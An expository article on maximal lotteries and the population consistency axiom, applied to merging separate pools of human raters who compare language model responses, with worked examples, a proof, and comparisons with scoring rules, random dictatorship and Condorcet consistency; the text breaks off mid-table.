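# Population consistency of maximal lotteries when separate rater pools are merged

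## What is a maximal lottery?

To train or test a language model, developers often use many thousands of comparisons by human raters. For each comparison, a rater sees a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. Suppose a developer hires raters through two vendors, and both groups compare the same three responses, a, b and c, to the same prompt. The raters disagree both within and between the two groups, but the developer still wants one answer from the merged data about how the model should reply.

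Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, treats this as an election. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when raters really disagree, fitting a model to their comparisons amounts to applying a voting rule as well as doing statistical estimation, whether or not anyone chose that rule deliberately. Maximal lotteries are an unusual voting rule because they produce a set of probabilities over the responses and only sometimes a single winner. Under this rule, if two groups separately arrive at the same probabilities, the merged group can keep them, a property voting theorists call population consistency.

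### Pools, profiles and margins

A rater pool, which voting theorists would call an electorate, is a group of people whose preferences are collected together, such as one vendor's annotators or the members of one demographic group. For simplicity, we assume that every rater ranks all the responses from best to worst without ties. A pool's preference profile is then the number of raters who hold each ranking, regardless of who they are.

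Say the first vendor supplies three raters. One ranks a over b over c, another ranks b over c over a, and the last ranks c over a over b. For any pair of responses, the margin is the share of raters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. Two of these three raters prefer a to b, so the margin of a over b is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The margin matrix M collects these numbers for all pairs:

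| Margin of row over column | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| b | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| c | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

The diagonal of M is zero, and swapping a and b reverses the sign, so M(b,a) = −M(a,b). This makes M skew-symmetric, and most of what follows comes from that property. Some authors use head counts instead of shares, which multiplies every entry by the number of raters but doesn't change the rule.

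M does not record which raters contributed to a margin or how strongly they feel, so two quite different profiles can have the same M. However, a rule that needs only M can run on incomplete or even inconsistent individual preferences, an advantage Brandt (2017) notes in *Rolling the Dice*, his survey of voting rules that use chance. This matters in practice because rater data usually arrive as separate pairwise comparisons.

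A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote, which is a strong reason to choose it when a pool has one. Its row in M has only positive entries apart from the zero on the diagonal.

In the first vendor's pool, no response beats both of the others. By two votes to one, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preference is cyclic. Whichever response the developer chooses, two of the three raters would prefer the same alternative. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same profile, with three people ranking three colours, as their example of a group without a consensus choice.

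### The definition

A lottery is a probability distribution over the available responses. Write p(a), p(b) and p(c) for the probabilities, and suppose the developer lets chance pick the reply accordingly, while a challenger always replies with a. The expected margin of the lottery over the challenger is

p(a)·M(a,a) + p(b)·M(b,a) + p(c)·M(c,a).

That sum is the entry for a in the row vector pᵀM ("p-transpose times M"), and the entries for b and c are the expected margins over those two. A lottery p is maximal if every entry of pᵀM is at least 0. Brandl and Brandt (2026) state the definition this way in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*.

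So no single response beats a maximal lottery p on average. No rival lottery q does either, because the expected margin of p over q is a weighted average of p's expected margins over single responses, which are all at least 0. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) states the condition in terms of win rates. If we draw one response from p and one from q, show both to a random rater, and count a tie as half a win, the response from p wins at least half the time.

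For the three-rater cycle, the lottery that gives each response probability 1/3 passes the test. Against a, it gains 1/3 · 1/3 through c and loses 1/3 · 1/3 through b, for a total of zero. The other two entries are zero by the same calculation.

If the pool has a Condorcet winner, the rule chooses it. Any lottery that puts some probability on other responses has a negative expected margin against the Condorcet winner, because the winner beats each of them and only ties with itself. Choosing that response with certainty is therefore the only maximal lottery, so the rule randomizes only when there is no Condorcet winner.

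A maximal lottery can also be described as an optimal strategy in a two-player game. Each player names a response without seeing the other's choice, and the second player then pays the first the margin of the first's response over the second's. (If the margin is negative, the first pays the second.) The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric, because both face the same options and payoffs. For the three-rater cycle, it is rock-paper-scissors. An optimal strategy is a randomised strategy with the highest worst-case expected payoff. The game is hypothetical, and raters do not play it against each other. Rivest and Shen state in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory* that they use the game to compare ways of picking a winner and not to model voters as strategists.

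### Existence, uniqueness and computation

A maximal lottery always exists, even when there is no Condorcet winner. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It guarantees that every finite zero-sum game has a value v, meaning that the first player has a randomised strategy that secures at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that concedes at most v on average. In a symmetric game, swapping the players changes nothing, so v = −v and v must be zero. The first player therefore has a strategy p that secures at least 0 on average against every response, which is the condition pᵀM ≥ 0.

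A pool can have more than one maximal lottery. If it consists of two raters with exactly opposite rankings, every margin is zero and every lottery is maximal. The maximal lottery is unique when the number of raters is odd and all rankings are strict. If k of n raters prefer one response to another, the head-count margin is k − (n − k) = 2k − n, which is odd whenever n is odd. Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton (1997), in *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games*, proved that a symmetric zero-sum game whose off-diagonal payoffs are all odd integers has exactly one equilibrium.

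A parity argument helps explain the result. Let m be the number of responses that appear in at least one maximal lottery. Any two maximal lotteries tie with each other, so each must break even against every response the other uses. The probabilities in any maximal lottery therefore solve m linear equations whose coefficients are zero on the diagonal and odd elsewhere. Checking only whether the coefficients are odd or even shows that at least m − 1 of these equations are independent. This means the solutions form at most a line, and only one point on it has probabilities that add up to 1.

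Merging two pools of odd size produces a pool of even size, so a unique maximal lottery is no longer guaranteed, although ties remain an edge case. Brandt reports that profiles with several maximal lotteries become negligible as the number of raters grows. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) show in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that an arbitrarily small change in the shares of raters can turn such a profile into one with a unique lottery.

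Finding a maximal lottery means solving a system of linear constraints. The probabilities p must be non-negative and sum to 1, and each response's entry of pᵀM must also be non-negative. Linear programming solves such systems in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable even with many candidates.

### Three responses in a cycle

With three responses the answer fits in one line. Suppose a beats b by a margin x, b beats c by y, and c beats a by z, all three positive. The conditions for a maximal lottery are:

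- against a: z·p(c) − x·p(b) ≥ 0
- against b: x·p(a) − y·p(c) ≥ 0
- against c: y·p(b) − z·p(a) ≥ 0

Multiply the line for a by y, the line for b by z and the line for c by x, then add them up. Everything cancels and the total is zero. Non-negative numbers that sum to zero are all zero, so each inequality is in fact an equation. Solving them gives

p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = y : z : x.

Each response gets a probability proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two.

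Let the second vendor supply two raters, one who ranks a over b over c and one who ranks b over c over a. The merged pool now has five raters, whose rankings match an example in Brandt's survey:

| Number of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a over b over c |
| 2 | b over c over a |
| 1 | c over a over b |

Here a beats b by three votes to two, b beats c by four to one, and c beats a by three to two. The margins are x = 1/5, y = 3/5 and z = 1/5. They add up to 1, so the formula gives p(a) = 3/5, p(b) = 1/5 and p(c) = 1/5.

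Alternative a gets so much probability because it is the only one that beats b. Its margin over b is narrow, while b beats c heavily, so the lottery needs three units of probability on a to offset the loss to b from each unit on c. First-place counts alone would not have suggested this result, since a and b each come first for two raters, yet a gets three times the probability of b.

A change by one rater can also shift the probabilities sharply. If the single rater in the last row swaps c and a, then a beats both other responses, which makes it the Condorcet winner and raises its probability from 3/5 to 1.

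How often a real pool would need the lottery is an empirical question. Brandl and colleagues cite a summary of 37 empirical studies, published between 1955 and 2009, which concluded that majority cycles are probably not widespread. They also report simulations with 15 voters, under a model of preferences common in political science, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% with 50. When the lottery does randomise, it tends to do so over only a few alternatives. With up to 30 alternatives, the average number that received any probability stayed below four. None of this evidence comes from people comparing model responses. A developer can also sample as many responses from a language model as they like, and the simulations suggest that cycles become more common as the number of alternatives grows.

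### Origins, and the language model as a lottery

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in a 1965 paper, several decades before they were used in AI. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, arrived at the idea independently and worked it out in detail, describing a lottery that is "socially as preferred as every other lottery". Economists, political scientists, mathematicians and computer scientists have since rediscovered it or close variants. Rivest and Shen named theirs the "GT method", for game theory.

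These versions differ in how they treat the size of a majority. Kreweras used only the direction of each majority, which in the five-rater example would give 1/3 to each response instead of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Fishburn allowed a family of ways to weigh the margins, including Kreweras's and the plain margins. Brandl and colleagues and the recent papers on language models use the plain margins, and "maximal lottery" now usually refers to that version.

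A language model already produces a lottery, because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and then samples one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat this distribution as the lottery chosen by an electorate, which consists of the people whose comparisons make up the dataset. The alternatives are all responses up to some maximum length. Halpern and colleagues use the same reading with a finite list of candidate responses. For the merged pool above, the target would be a model that replies with a with probability 3/5, and with b and c with probability 1/5 each. Some training methods aim at such a target, but a trained model may not reach it.

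Randomness is easier to accept in choosing a model's responses than in politics. Brandl and colleagues concede that choosing a president by lottery would strike many people as a failure of democracy, and they suggest that the rule suits small, frequent decisions, such as which song an internet radio station should play next. A deployed model is closer to the radio station because it receives similar prompts many times a day, and over many conversations the probabilities become shares of the answers that users see. Each user still gets a single draw, though, and when majority preferences form a cycle, there is always another response that most raters prefer to the one drawn.

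## What does population consistency require, and why do maximal lotteries satisfy it?

Population consistency requires that any lottery a voting rule selects for each of two separate rater pools also be one it selects for the merged pool. For example, if a developer collects comparisons through two vendors and the rule selects the same lottery for each vendor's raters, it would be odd for the rule to reject that lottery when the two pools are merged.

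To write this as a formula, let f be the voting rule and f(R) the set of lotteries it selects for a profile R. It has to be a set because ties can leave a pool with several. If R' and R'' are the profiles of two pools with no rater in common, R' + R'' adds up how many raters hold each ranking. The axiom is then

f(R') ∩ f(R'') ⊆ f(R' + R'').

The left side contains the lotteries that both pools select, and the axiom requires the right side to contain all of them. The merged pool may select other lotteries as well. If the pools select no lottery in common, the left side is empty and the axiom holds automatically.

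In the earlier example, the two vendors' pools select no lottery in common. The first vendor's three raters have preferences that form a cycle, and they select only the lottery that gives each response probability 1/3. The second vendor's two raters agree that b is better than c and split on the other two pairs, so they select every lottery that gives c no probability. The five raters together select the lottery that gives a, b and c probabilities 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Neither pool selected this lottery, but that doesn't violate the axiom, which applies only when some lottery is selected by both pools.

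For a case where the axiom does apply, suppose a third vendor supplies seven raters:

| Number of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a over b over c |
| 2 | b over c over a |
| 2 | c over a over b |
| 1 | b over a over c |

Here a beats b by four votes to three, b beats c by five to two, and c beats a by four to three. The margins are 1/7, 3/7 and 1/7, so the formula for three-response cycles again assigns probability 3/5 to a and 1/5 to each of b and c. Population consistency requires all twelve raters together to select the same lottery, and they do, because their margins of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/6 are in the same proportion.

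### Pooling weights and copies of a pool

In this example, the five-rater pool makes up 5/12 of the merged population, and this share is its pooling weight, λ. Brandl and colleagues state the axiom for every λ between 0 and 1. If R' and R'' record shares of raters instead of head counts, the merged profile is λR' + (1 − λ)R'', and any lottery in both f(R') and f(R'') must also be in f(λR' + (1 − λ)R'').

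This version is more useful to a developer, because the number of raters hired through a vendor may have little bearing on how much their views should count. The developer might want two demographic groups to count equally, or in proportion to their shares of the model's users. If both groups select the same lottery, the axiom requires it to be among those selected for the merged pool under any of these weightings.

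Moving from head counts to arbitrary weights also requires homogeneity. A rule is homogeneous if copying the whole pool does not change the result, so that f(kR) = f(R) for every whole number k. To give the five-rater and seven-rater pools equal weight, we can take seven copies of the first and five of the second, so that each has 35 raters, and then merge them. Brandl and Brandt use this construction to extend the head-count axiom to every rational weight.

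Population consistency overlaps with homogeneity, which requires that copying a pool leave the set of selected lotteries unchanged. Merging a pool with an exact copy of itself is a special case of merging two pools that agree, so population consistency implies that every selected lottery remains selected. As Brandl and Brandt note, this is only half of homogeneity. The other half, that copying adds no new lotteries, needs a separate assumption.

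Population consistency does not imply homogeneity. Suppose a rule selects the maximal lotteries for pools of fewer than 100 raters and every lottery for larger pools. It satisfies population consistency, since any lottery selected for two separate pools is also selected when they merge into a large one. But it violates homogeneity, because copying a pool of 60 raters who all prefer a changes the result from a alone to every lottery. Homogeneity does not imply population consistency either. Any rule that depends only on the share of raters with each preference is homogeneous, but such a rule can still select a lottery for two different pools and reject it when they are merged.

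### Origins and motive

Brandl and colleagues trace the axiom to three independent sources, John Smith (1973), Peyton Young (1974), and Fine and Fine (1974). In *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, Smith looked for the conditions under which a voting procedure is a "point system", where each position in a voter's ranking earns a fixed number of points and the totals decide the outcome. The axiom suits point systems because the merged totals are the sums of the two pools' totals.

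None of this early work depended on lotteries, and the axiom makes sense for any kind of outcome. Young and Levenglick's *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1977) explains it with two committees that meet separately and reach the same ranking of the options. If the committees then meet together, that ranking should still be their consensus.

They also point out that how much population consistency requires depends on what counts as an outcome. If two committees agree on the best option but rank the rest differently, the axiom constrains a rule that selects winners but not one that selects whole rankings. For lotteries, the outcome is the complete set of probabilities, so two pools that both assign probability 3/5 to option *a* but divide the remaining 2/5 differently have not agreed in the axiom's sense.

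Brandl and colleagues offer a more political motive, which is to stop a central planner from gaining by how they partition the electorate. Suppose the full pool selects only lottery p, but the planner prefers q. Under a rule that violates the axiom, the planner might be able to split the raters into two groups that both select q, and then present q as everyone's choice. Population consistency prevents this because if both groups select q, the full pool must select it too, which contradicts the assumption that it selects only p.

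The protection is fairly narrow because it covers only splits in which every group selects the same lottery. In gerrymandering, the planner usually draws districts that disagree and wins most of them. A developer could do something similar by dividing raters into three groups and adopting whatever two of the three select. Population consistency doesn't prevent this because the third group selects a different lottery.

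*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) uses voting rules to evaluate AI agents, and it lists population consistency among the properties that maximal lotteries guarantee.

### The proof

To prove that maximal lotteries satisfy the axiom, let M' and M'' be the margin matrices of the two pools, M the matrix of the merged pool, and p a lottery that is maximal for both pools. By definition, every entry of pᵀM' and pᵀM'' is at least 0. We need to show the same for pᵀM.

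We start with a single pair of responses, a and b. The share of merged raters who prefer a to b is λ times the first pool's share plus (1 − λ) times the second pool's share. The share who prefer b to a is the same weighted average of the two opposite shares. Subtracting one from the other gives

M(a,b) = λM'(a,b) + (1 − λ)M''(a,b).

The same λ applies to every pair, so this holds for the whole matrix: M = λM' + (1 − λ)M''. Multiplying by pᵀ gives

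pᵀM = λ pᵀM' + (1 − λ) pᵀM''.

Since λ and 1 − λ are both non-negative, each entry on the right is a sum of two non-negative numbers. Every entry of pᵀM is therefore at least 0, so p is maximal for the merged pool. The same argument works for head-count margins, where both weights are 1, and for more than two pools, where the sum has more terms.

Suppose a challenger always replies with a, while the model draws its reply from p, and a random rater from the merged pool judges between them. The rater comes from the first pool with probability λ and from the second otherwise. On average, p at least breaks even against a in each pool, so it also does in the merged pool. The same reasoning applies to any other response the challenger could pick.

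Brandl and Brandt point out a close parallel with their earlier work in game theory, which characterised Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of stable play, partly by a consistency condition. Under this condition, if players may choose the same strategies in each of two games with the same available actions, they may also choose them in any weighted average of the games. Merging rater pools likewise takes a weighted average of the hypothetical games behind maximal lotteries.

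The result also has a geometric explanation. For a fixed lottery p, the condition pᵀM ≥ 0 is a list of linear inequalities in the margins, so the matrices for which p is maximal form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. Merging two pools gives a matrix on the segment between their matrices, at a position set by the pooling weight, so a lottery that is maximal for both pools is also maximal for the merged pool.

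Brandl and colleagues observe that with only two responses, population consistency makes a rule monotonic, meaning that the probability of a can't rise and then fall back as its support grows. Suppose a rule selected the same lottery when 55% or 75% of raters prefer a, but only a different lottery at 65%. Merging equal-sized pools at 55% and 75% would produce a pool at 65%, so the rule would violate population consistency.

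The proof requires both pools to have judged the same responses, because otherwise their matrices would have different rows and columns and we couldn't add them. It also requires the payoffs to be linear in votes, so that each rater moves a margin by the same amount regardless of how the others vote. Brandl and colleagues consider a variant that cubes every margin before solving the game. This variant violates the axiom because the cube of an average is generally not the average of the cubes.

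Finally, each pool needs one weight that applies to all pairs of responses. This condition is easy to break without noticing. If the first vendor supplied most of the comparisons between a and b, and the second most of those between b and c, margins computed from the combined data would weight the vendors differently on different pairs, so M = λM' + (1 − λ)M'' would not hold for any single λ.

The proof does not assume that individual raters have consistent rankings. Brandl and colleagues note that maximal lotteries still satisfy population consistency when individual preferences are incomplete or even cyclic. The proof also does not require either pool to have a unique maximal lottery.

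### The strong version fails

Young and Levenglick use a stricter form of the axiom. In their version, if two pools have any selected outcomes in common, the merged pool must select exactly those and no others. Voting theorists often call this reinforcement. For lotteries it replaces the inclusion with an equality:

f(R') ∩ f(R'') = f(R' + R'') whenever the left side is not empty.

Maximal lotteries do not satisfy this version. Take the first vendor's three-rater cycle and add a pool of three raters with exactly the reversed rankings: c over b over a, a over c over b, and b over a over c. The margins are:

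| Pair | First pool | Reversed pool | Merged pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| b over c | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| c over a | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

The reversed pool is also a cycle with equal margins, so both pools select only the uniform lottery, which gives each response probability 1/3. In the merged pool every pair is tied, so every lottery is maximal, including the one that always selects a. The uniform lottery is still maximal, as the ordinary axiom requires, but it is no longer the only one. Brandl and colleagues generalize this example to any two pools with completely opposed preferences, since merging them makes every lottery maximal.

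They also point out that failures of this kind occur only when there is a tie. If the merged pool has a unique maximal lottery, any lottery that both pools select must be that one, so the strong version holds as well. Such ties are rare in large pools, so the two versions almost always coincide. The strong version is also demanding. Brandl and colleagues mention that even the Pareto rule, which rejects a response only if some other response is better for everyone, violates it.

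The difference can still matter in practice, because a developer who runs a linear programme on the six raters above will get only one of the maximal lotteries, and which one depends on the software. It could be the uniform lottery or the one that picks a with certainty. Population consistency guarantees that the agreed lottery is a correct answer, but the developer may have to request it explicitly.

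A seventh rater who ranks a over b over c would break the tie. Response a would then beat both other responses by four votes to three, making it the Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery would select it with probability 1. The two pools of three had agreed on the uniform lottery, but the axiom permits this change because the seventh rater, as a one-person pool, selects only a and so did not share that agreement.

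### Agreement between opposed pools

The example with reversed rankings also suggests an objection to the axiom. The two pools select the same lottery, yet they disagree about every pair of responses, and each rater in one pool has a counterpart in the other with the exact opposite ranking. It seems strange to call this agreement, and even stranger to require the merged pool to select the same lottery because of it.

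I think the objection is right that a shared lottery is weak evidence that two groups value the same things. A developer who sees two vendors arrive at the same probabilities would have to compare the margin matrices to find out whether their raters have similar preferences.

Population consistency remains plausible even when two pools select the same lottery p for quite different reasons. A pool selects p when no response beats p in expected margin, so two pools can both select p as long as neither has a majority objection to it. The first pool accepts the uniform lottery because any fixed reply would lose to another by two votes to one. The same is true of the reversed pool, although a different reply would win. If neither pool has an objection on average, it is hard to see why the merged pool would have one.

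The objection has more force against the strong version, which would require the six raters to keep the uniform lottery and reject always replying with a, even though no majority of the six prefers anything else to a. The cycles that made randomisation attractive have cancelled out, so there is no longer a reason to insist on it, and the failure of the strong version seems reasonable here.

### Exact agreement is rare when the lottery is mixed

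How often two pools select the same lottery depends heavily on whether that lottery mixes several responses. This follows from the definition by the calculation below, which is not a published result.

Suppose a lottery p is maximal in the first pool and gives positive probability to k responses. For p to be maximal in the second pool as well, every entry of pᵀM'' must be at least 0. The average of these entries, weighted by the probabilities in p, is the expected margin of p over itself, which is zero. Since no entry is negative and each of the k responses has positive weight, their entries must all be exactly 0.

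That gives k equations. One is redundant because the weighted average of the entries is zero for any margin matrix, so once k − 1 entries are zero, the last must be too. The second pool's margins must therefore satisfy k − 1 independent equalities. The responses that p doesn't use add only inequalities, which are easier to meet.

When p puts all its probability on one response, k is 1 and there are no equalities. The only requirement on the second pool is that no majority prefers another response to that one. If that response is also the second pool's Condorcet winner, the pools can still agree despite a good deal of noise in the rankings. For example, in a pool of 1,000 raters where the winner's closest contest is 550 to 450, any 49 raters could change their rankings in any way and the winner would still win every contest by at least 501 to 499.

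For a pool of raters to produce a particular lottery over three responses, its margins must satisfy two exact equalities. If the lottery assigns 3/5 to a and 1/5 each to b and c, the margin of b over c must be exactly three times the margin of a over b and three times that of c over a. The third vendor's seven raters meet this condition, but a change in one rater's ranking can break it. If the rater who ranks b over a over c swaps the last two, c beats a by five votes to two instead of four to three. The lottery then assigns 3/7 to a, 3/7 to b and 1/7 to c, and no longer matches the five-rater pool's lottery.

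When both pools mix the same three responses with the same probabilities, the two equalities also require the second pool's three margins to equal the first pool's multiplied by a single number. That number can be positive, zero or negative, and it is −1 for the reversed cycle. With five responses, there are ten margins and only four equalities, so pools with different preferences can select the same lottery in many more ways.

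In a large pool, one rater changes the probabilities much less, but exact agreement between pools is no easier to reach. Take 300 raters divided equally among the three rankings of the original cycle, which select the uniform lottery. If one rater who ranks a over b over c swaps a and b, the probabilities become roughly 33.6%, 33.6% and 32.9%. A developer would probably regard this as the same lottery, but the axiom applies only when the pools' lotteries are identical. Whether close lotteries remain close after a merger needs a separate analysis.

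Suppose the first pool selects the uniform lottery over three responses, and each rater in the second pool is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, independently of the others. With three raters in the second pool, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings form a cycle, so the chance that this pool also selects the uniform lottery is 1/18, or 5.6%. With 101 raters the chance is about 0.27%, and it then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the pool. If the first pool instead has a Condorcet winner, the chance that the second pool has the same one is about 31% with three raters and about 30% with 101.

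Brandl and colleagues note that social choice theorists consider this model of random rankings highly unrealistic. For mixed lotteries, though, the model probably overstates how often the equalities hold. It makes every margin zero on average, and the equalities hold when all margins are zero, so sampling noise alone sometimes satisfies them. If the margins in the wider population miss the equalities by even a small amount, the chance that a pool satisfies them exactly falls exponentially as the pool grows.

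In practice, then, the agreements that population consistency preserves will mostly be on a Condorcet winner. In the simulations mentioned earlier, such winners became less common as the number of alternatives grew, so a developer who compares many candidate responses per prompt should expect fewer agreements for the axiom to preserve.

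## Which other aggregation rules keep the agreement of two pools?

Some rules much older and simpler than maximal lotteries also satisfy population consistency, including plurality voting, but most rules that respect pairwise majorities violate it.

### Rules that add up points

Smith's point systems, also called scoring rules, select the response with the most points. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for any other. With three responses, Borda's rule gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third.

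The five-rater and seven-rater pools from the earlier example, which share a maximal lottery, also agree under Borda's rule:

| Borda points | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five raters | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Seven raters | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| All twelve | 12 | 14 | 10 |

Response b leads in both pools, so it also leads in the total. The same holds for any scoring rule and any pooling weight, because a weighted sum of two leads is still a lead. Rules that keep the agreement of two pools can still disagree with one another. For these pools, the maximal lottery gives b a probability of only 1/5, while Borda's rule selects b outright.

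Scoring rules even satisfy the strong version of the axiom, which maximal lotteries fail. If b has the highest score in both pools, alone or tied, then a can tie with b in the merged pool only if it ties with b in each. Under plurality, for example, the five raters give a and b two first places each, and the seven raters give b three and a and c two each. Since a ties with b only in the first pool, b alone wins the merged pool, with five first places to four for a and three for c.

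Smith and Young proved in the 1970s that, under mild conditions, only scoring rules have this property. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) states Young's 1975 version, which covers rules that select one or more responses and treat all raters alike and all responses alike. If such a rule is also continuous, meaning that enough copies of one pool outweigh any fixed second pool so that the second can only break ties, it satisfies the strong axiom if and only if it is a scoring rule. Without continuity, the theorem also allows rules that break ties with further scoring rules, such as plurality with ties broken by Borda points.

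Geometry gives some idea of why points appear. Each pool can be described by the share of raters who hold each ranking, which gives it a location in space. Population consistency means that the pools for which the rule selects a given response form a convex set. These convex sets cover the whole space, and where two of them meet only along a border, that border must be flat. A flat border corresponds to a linear equation in the shares, so deciding between the two responses amounts to comparing two weighted sums. Because the rule treats responses alike, the weights can depend only on a response's position in each ranking, so they act as points awarded for each position.

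Maximal lotteries don't contradict this theorem, since they select lotteries and satisfy only the weaker version of the axiom. Some rules that select responses also satisfy the weaker version without being scoring rules. The Pareto rule is one, because a unanimous objection in the merged pool would also be unanimous in each original pool, but it often leaves a developer with a long list of responses and no way to choose among them.

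### Drawing one rater at random

Random dictatorship picks one rater uniformly at random and uses that rater's favourite response. Each response therefore gets a probability equal to the share of raters who rank it first. In a merged pool, this share is the weighted average of the shares in the two pools, so if both pools give a response probability 2/5, the merged pool does too.

Under random dictatorship, the merged pool's lottery is always the weighted average of the two pools' lotteries, even when those lotteries differ. Population consistency doesn't require this. If 30% of one pool and 50% of an equally weighted pool rank *a* first, *a* has a 40% chance of being chosen in the merged pool.

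Random dictatorship differs most from maximal lotteries when there is a clear majority. Brandl and colleagues give a profile in which half the raters rank a over b over c, a third rank a over c over b, and a sixth rank b over c over a. The maximal lottery always selects a, the Condorcet winner, but random dictatorship selects b one time in six, even though five raters in six prefer a. However, random dictatorship gives raters no reason to misreport their favourites. A theorem by Allan Gibbard implies that random dictatorships are the only rules that both have this property and never select a response if there is another that every rater prefers.

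Raters who compare model responses may want to mark two as equally good. The usual way to extend random dictatorship to such ties is random serial dictatorship, which puts the raters in random order. The first rater narrows the options to their favourites, the second narrows what remains, and so on. Brandl and colleagues note that this rule satisfies population consistency only when preferences are strict.

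Ties can break this agreement. Suppose the first pool has one rater who ranks a and b equally, above c, and another who ranks c over a over b. If the rater with the tie goes first, the other picks a from the remaining pair, and if the other goes first, c wins, so a and c each have probability 1/2. The second pool has one rater who ranks a over b over c and one with the reverse ranking, which gives the same lottery. In the merged pool, b wins if the rater with the tie goes first and the rater who ranks c over b over a goes second. This happens with probability 1/4 · 1/3 = 1/12, so b can win in the merged pool even though it had no chance in either original pool.

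### The conflict with Condorcet's principle

Condorcet held that a voting rule should select the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Scoring rules can't always do this. Brandt and colleagues describe a pool of five raters in which two rank a over b over c, one ranks b over a over c, one ranks b over c over a, and one ranks c over a over b. Response a is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. But a and b each come first twice, second twice and last once, so every scoring rule gives them equal points and none can select a alone.

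Young and Levenglick proved that no rule that selects responses can satisfy both population consistency and Condorcet's principle. They stated the theorem for a strong version of population consistency, but Brandl and colleagues point out that the proof also covers the weaker one.

Nine raters are enough to show the conflict. The first pool has six, two for each of the rankings a over b over c, b over c over a, and c over a over b. The second pool has three, two who rank a over c over b and one who ranks c over a over b. The votes are:

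| Contest | First pool | Second pool | Merged pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 4–2 | 3–0 | 7–2 |
| b against c | 4–2 | 0–3 | 4–5 |
| c against a | 4–2 | 1–2 | 5–4 |

The first pool is a symmetric cycle, so a rule that treats raters and responses alike must declare a three-way tie. In the second pool, a beats both other responses, so Condorcet's principle requires the rule to select a alone. So a is among the winners in both pools, and population consistency requires it to be among the winners in the merged pool too. But in the merged pool, c beats each of the other responses by five votes to four, so Condorcet's principle requires the rule to select c alone.

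Giving up equal treatment doesn't help, because a rule that breaks the tie in the first pool must still select some response, and we can relabel the second pool so that this response takes the role of *a*.

With three responses, this conflict first becomes unavoidable at nine raters. Brandt and colleagues constructed a rule that satisfies both requirements for up to eight raters in total. It selects the response whose worst pairwise result is least bad, then breaks ties with an elaborate set of points that they found by computer. The strong version of the axiom already conflicts with Condorcet's principle at eight raters, or at five if the rule must also treat all raters equally and all responses equally.

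The example depends on the first pool's cycle, which can be interpreted in two ways. Borda's rule gives every response six points in that pool, so the merged pool selects a, as the second pool would alone, with 11 points to 10 for c and 6 for b. This is sensible to someone who regards a symmetric cycle as an uninformative tie. However, the six raters in the cycle prefer c to a by four votes to two, which outweighs the second pool's two-to-one preference for a. A developer who follows Borda's rule therefore has to justify selecting a to the five of nine raters who prefer c to a.

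*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* compares nine rules, which fall into four groups on these two requirements:

| Rule | Satisfies population consistency | Always selects a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, approval voting | yes | no |
| Single transferable vote | no | no |
| Copeland, ranked pairs, Schulze, Kemeny | no | yes |
| Maximal lotteries | yes | yes |

Approval voting lets raters mark any number of responses as acceptable and counts the marks. The four rules in the third row start from pairwise majorities and differ in how they resolve cycles. Copeland's rule, for example, counts how many pairwise contests each response wins.

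### How maximal lotteries avoid the conflict

In the nine-rater example, maximal lotteries select only the uniform lottery for the first pool and only the lottery that always replies with a for the second. For the merged pool they select c with certainty, as Condorcet's principle requires. This doesn't violate population consistency because no lottery is selected for both pools.

If a rule returns a three-way tie for the first pool, then a, b and c are each acceptable replies on their own, so a counts as a point of agreement with the second pool. Under maximal lotteries, only the mixture of the three is acceptable for the first pool, because each reply on its own loses to another by four votes to two.

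Kemeny's rule avoids the conflict in a similar way if its outcome is a whole ranking. For each possible ranking, the rule counts how often raters disagree with that ranking about a pair of responses, and it selects the ranking with the smallest total. These totals add up across pools just as points do, so two pools that select the same ranking keep it when they merge. In the nine-rater example, the first pool selects the three rankings that its raters hold, and the second selects a over c over b, so the pools select no ranking in common. The table lists Kemeny's rule as violating population consistency because the outcome there is only the top response.

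A developer who needs a single fixed reply can't use a lottery to avoid Young and Levenglick's theorem. If they always deploy the maximal lottery's most probable response, their procedure selects responses and follows Condorcet's principle, so the theorem applies and the procedure may not keep the lottery's guarantee of consistency. In the first pool all three responses are equally probable, and in the second a is the most probable, but in the merged pool c is the most probable.

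The escape may also achieve less than expected, even for a developer willing to randomise. Response a has probability 1/3 in the first pool and 1 in the second, but 0 after the merger. Population consistency permits this because the two pools' lotteries differ, though a developer might have expected the merged probability to lie between 1/3 and 1.

### Cubing the margins destroys the property

The variant that cubes the margins might appeal to a developer who thinks that large majorities deserve extra weight. Cubing preserves the direction of each majority, so the rule still selects Condorcet winners. An example with four responses shows how it can break an agreement between two pools:

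| Margin | First pool | Second pool | Equal merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b over c | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| c over a | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a over d | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
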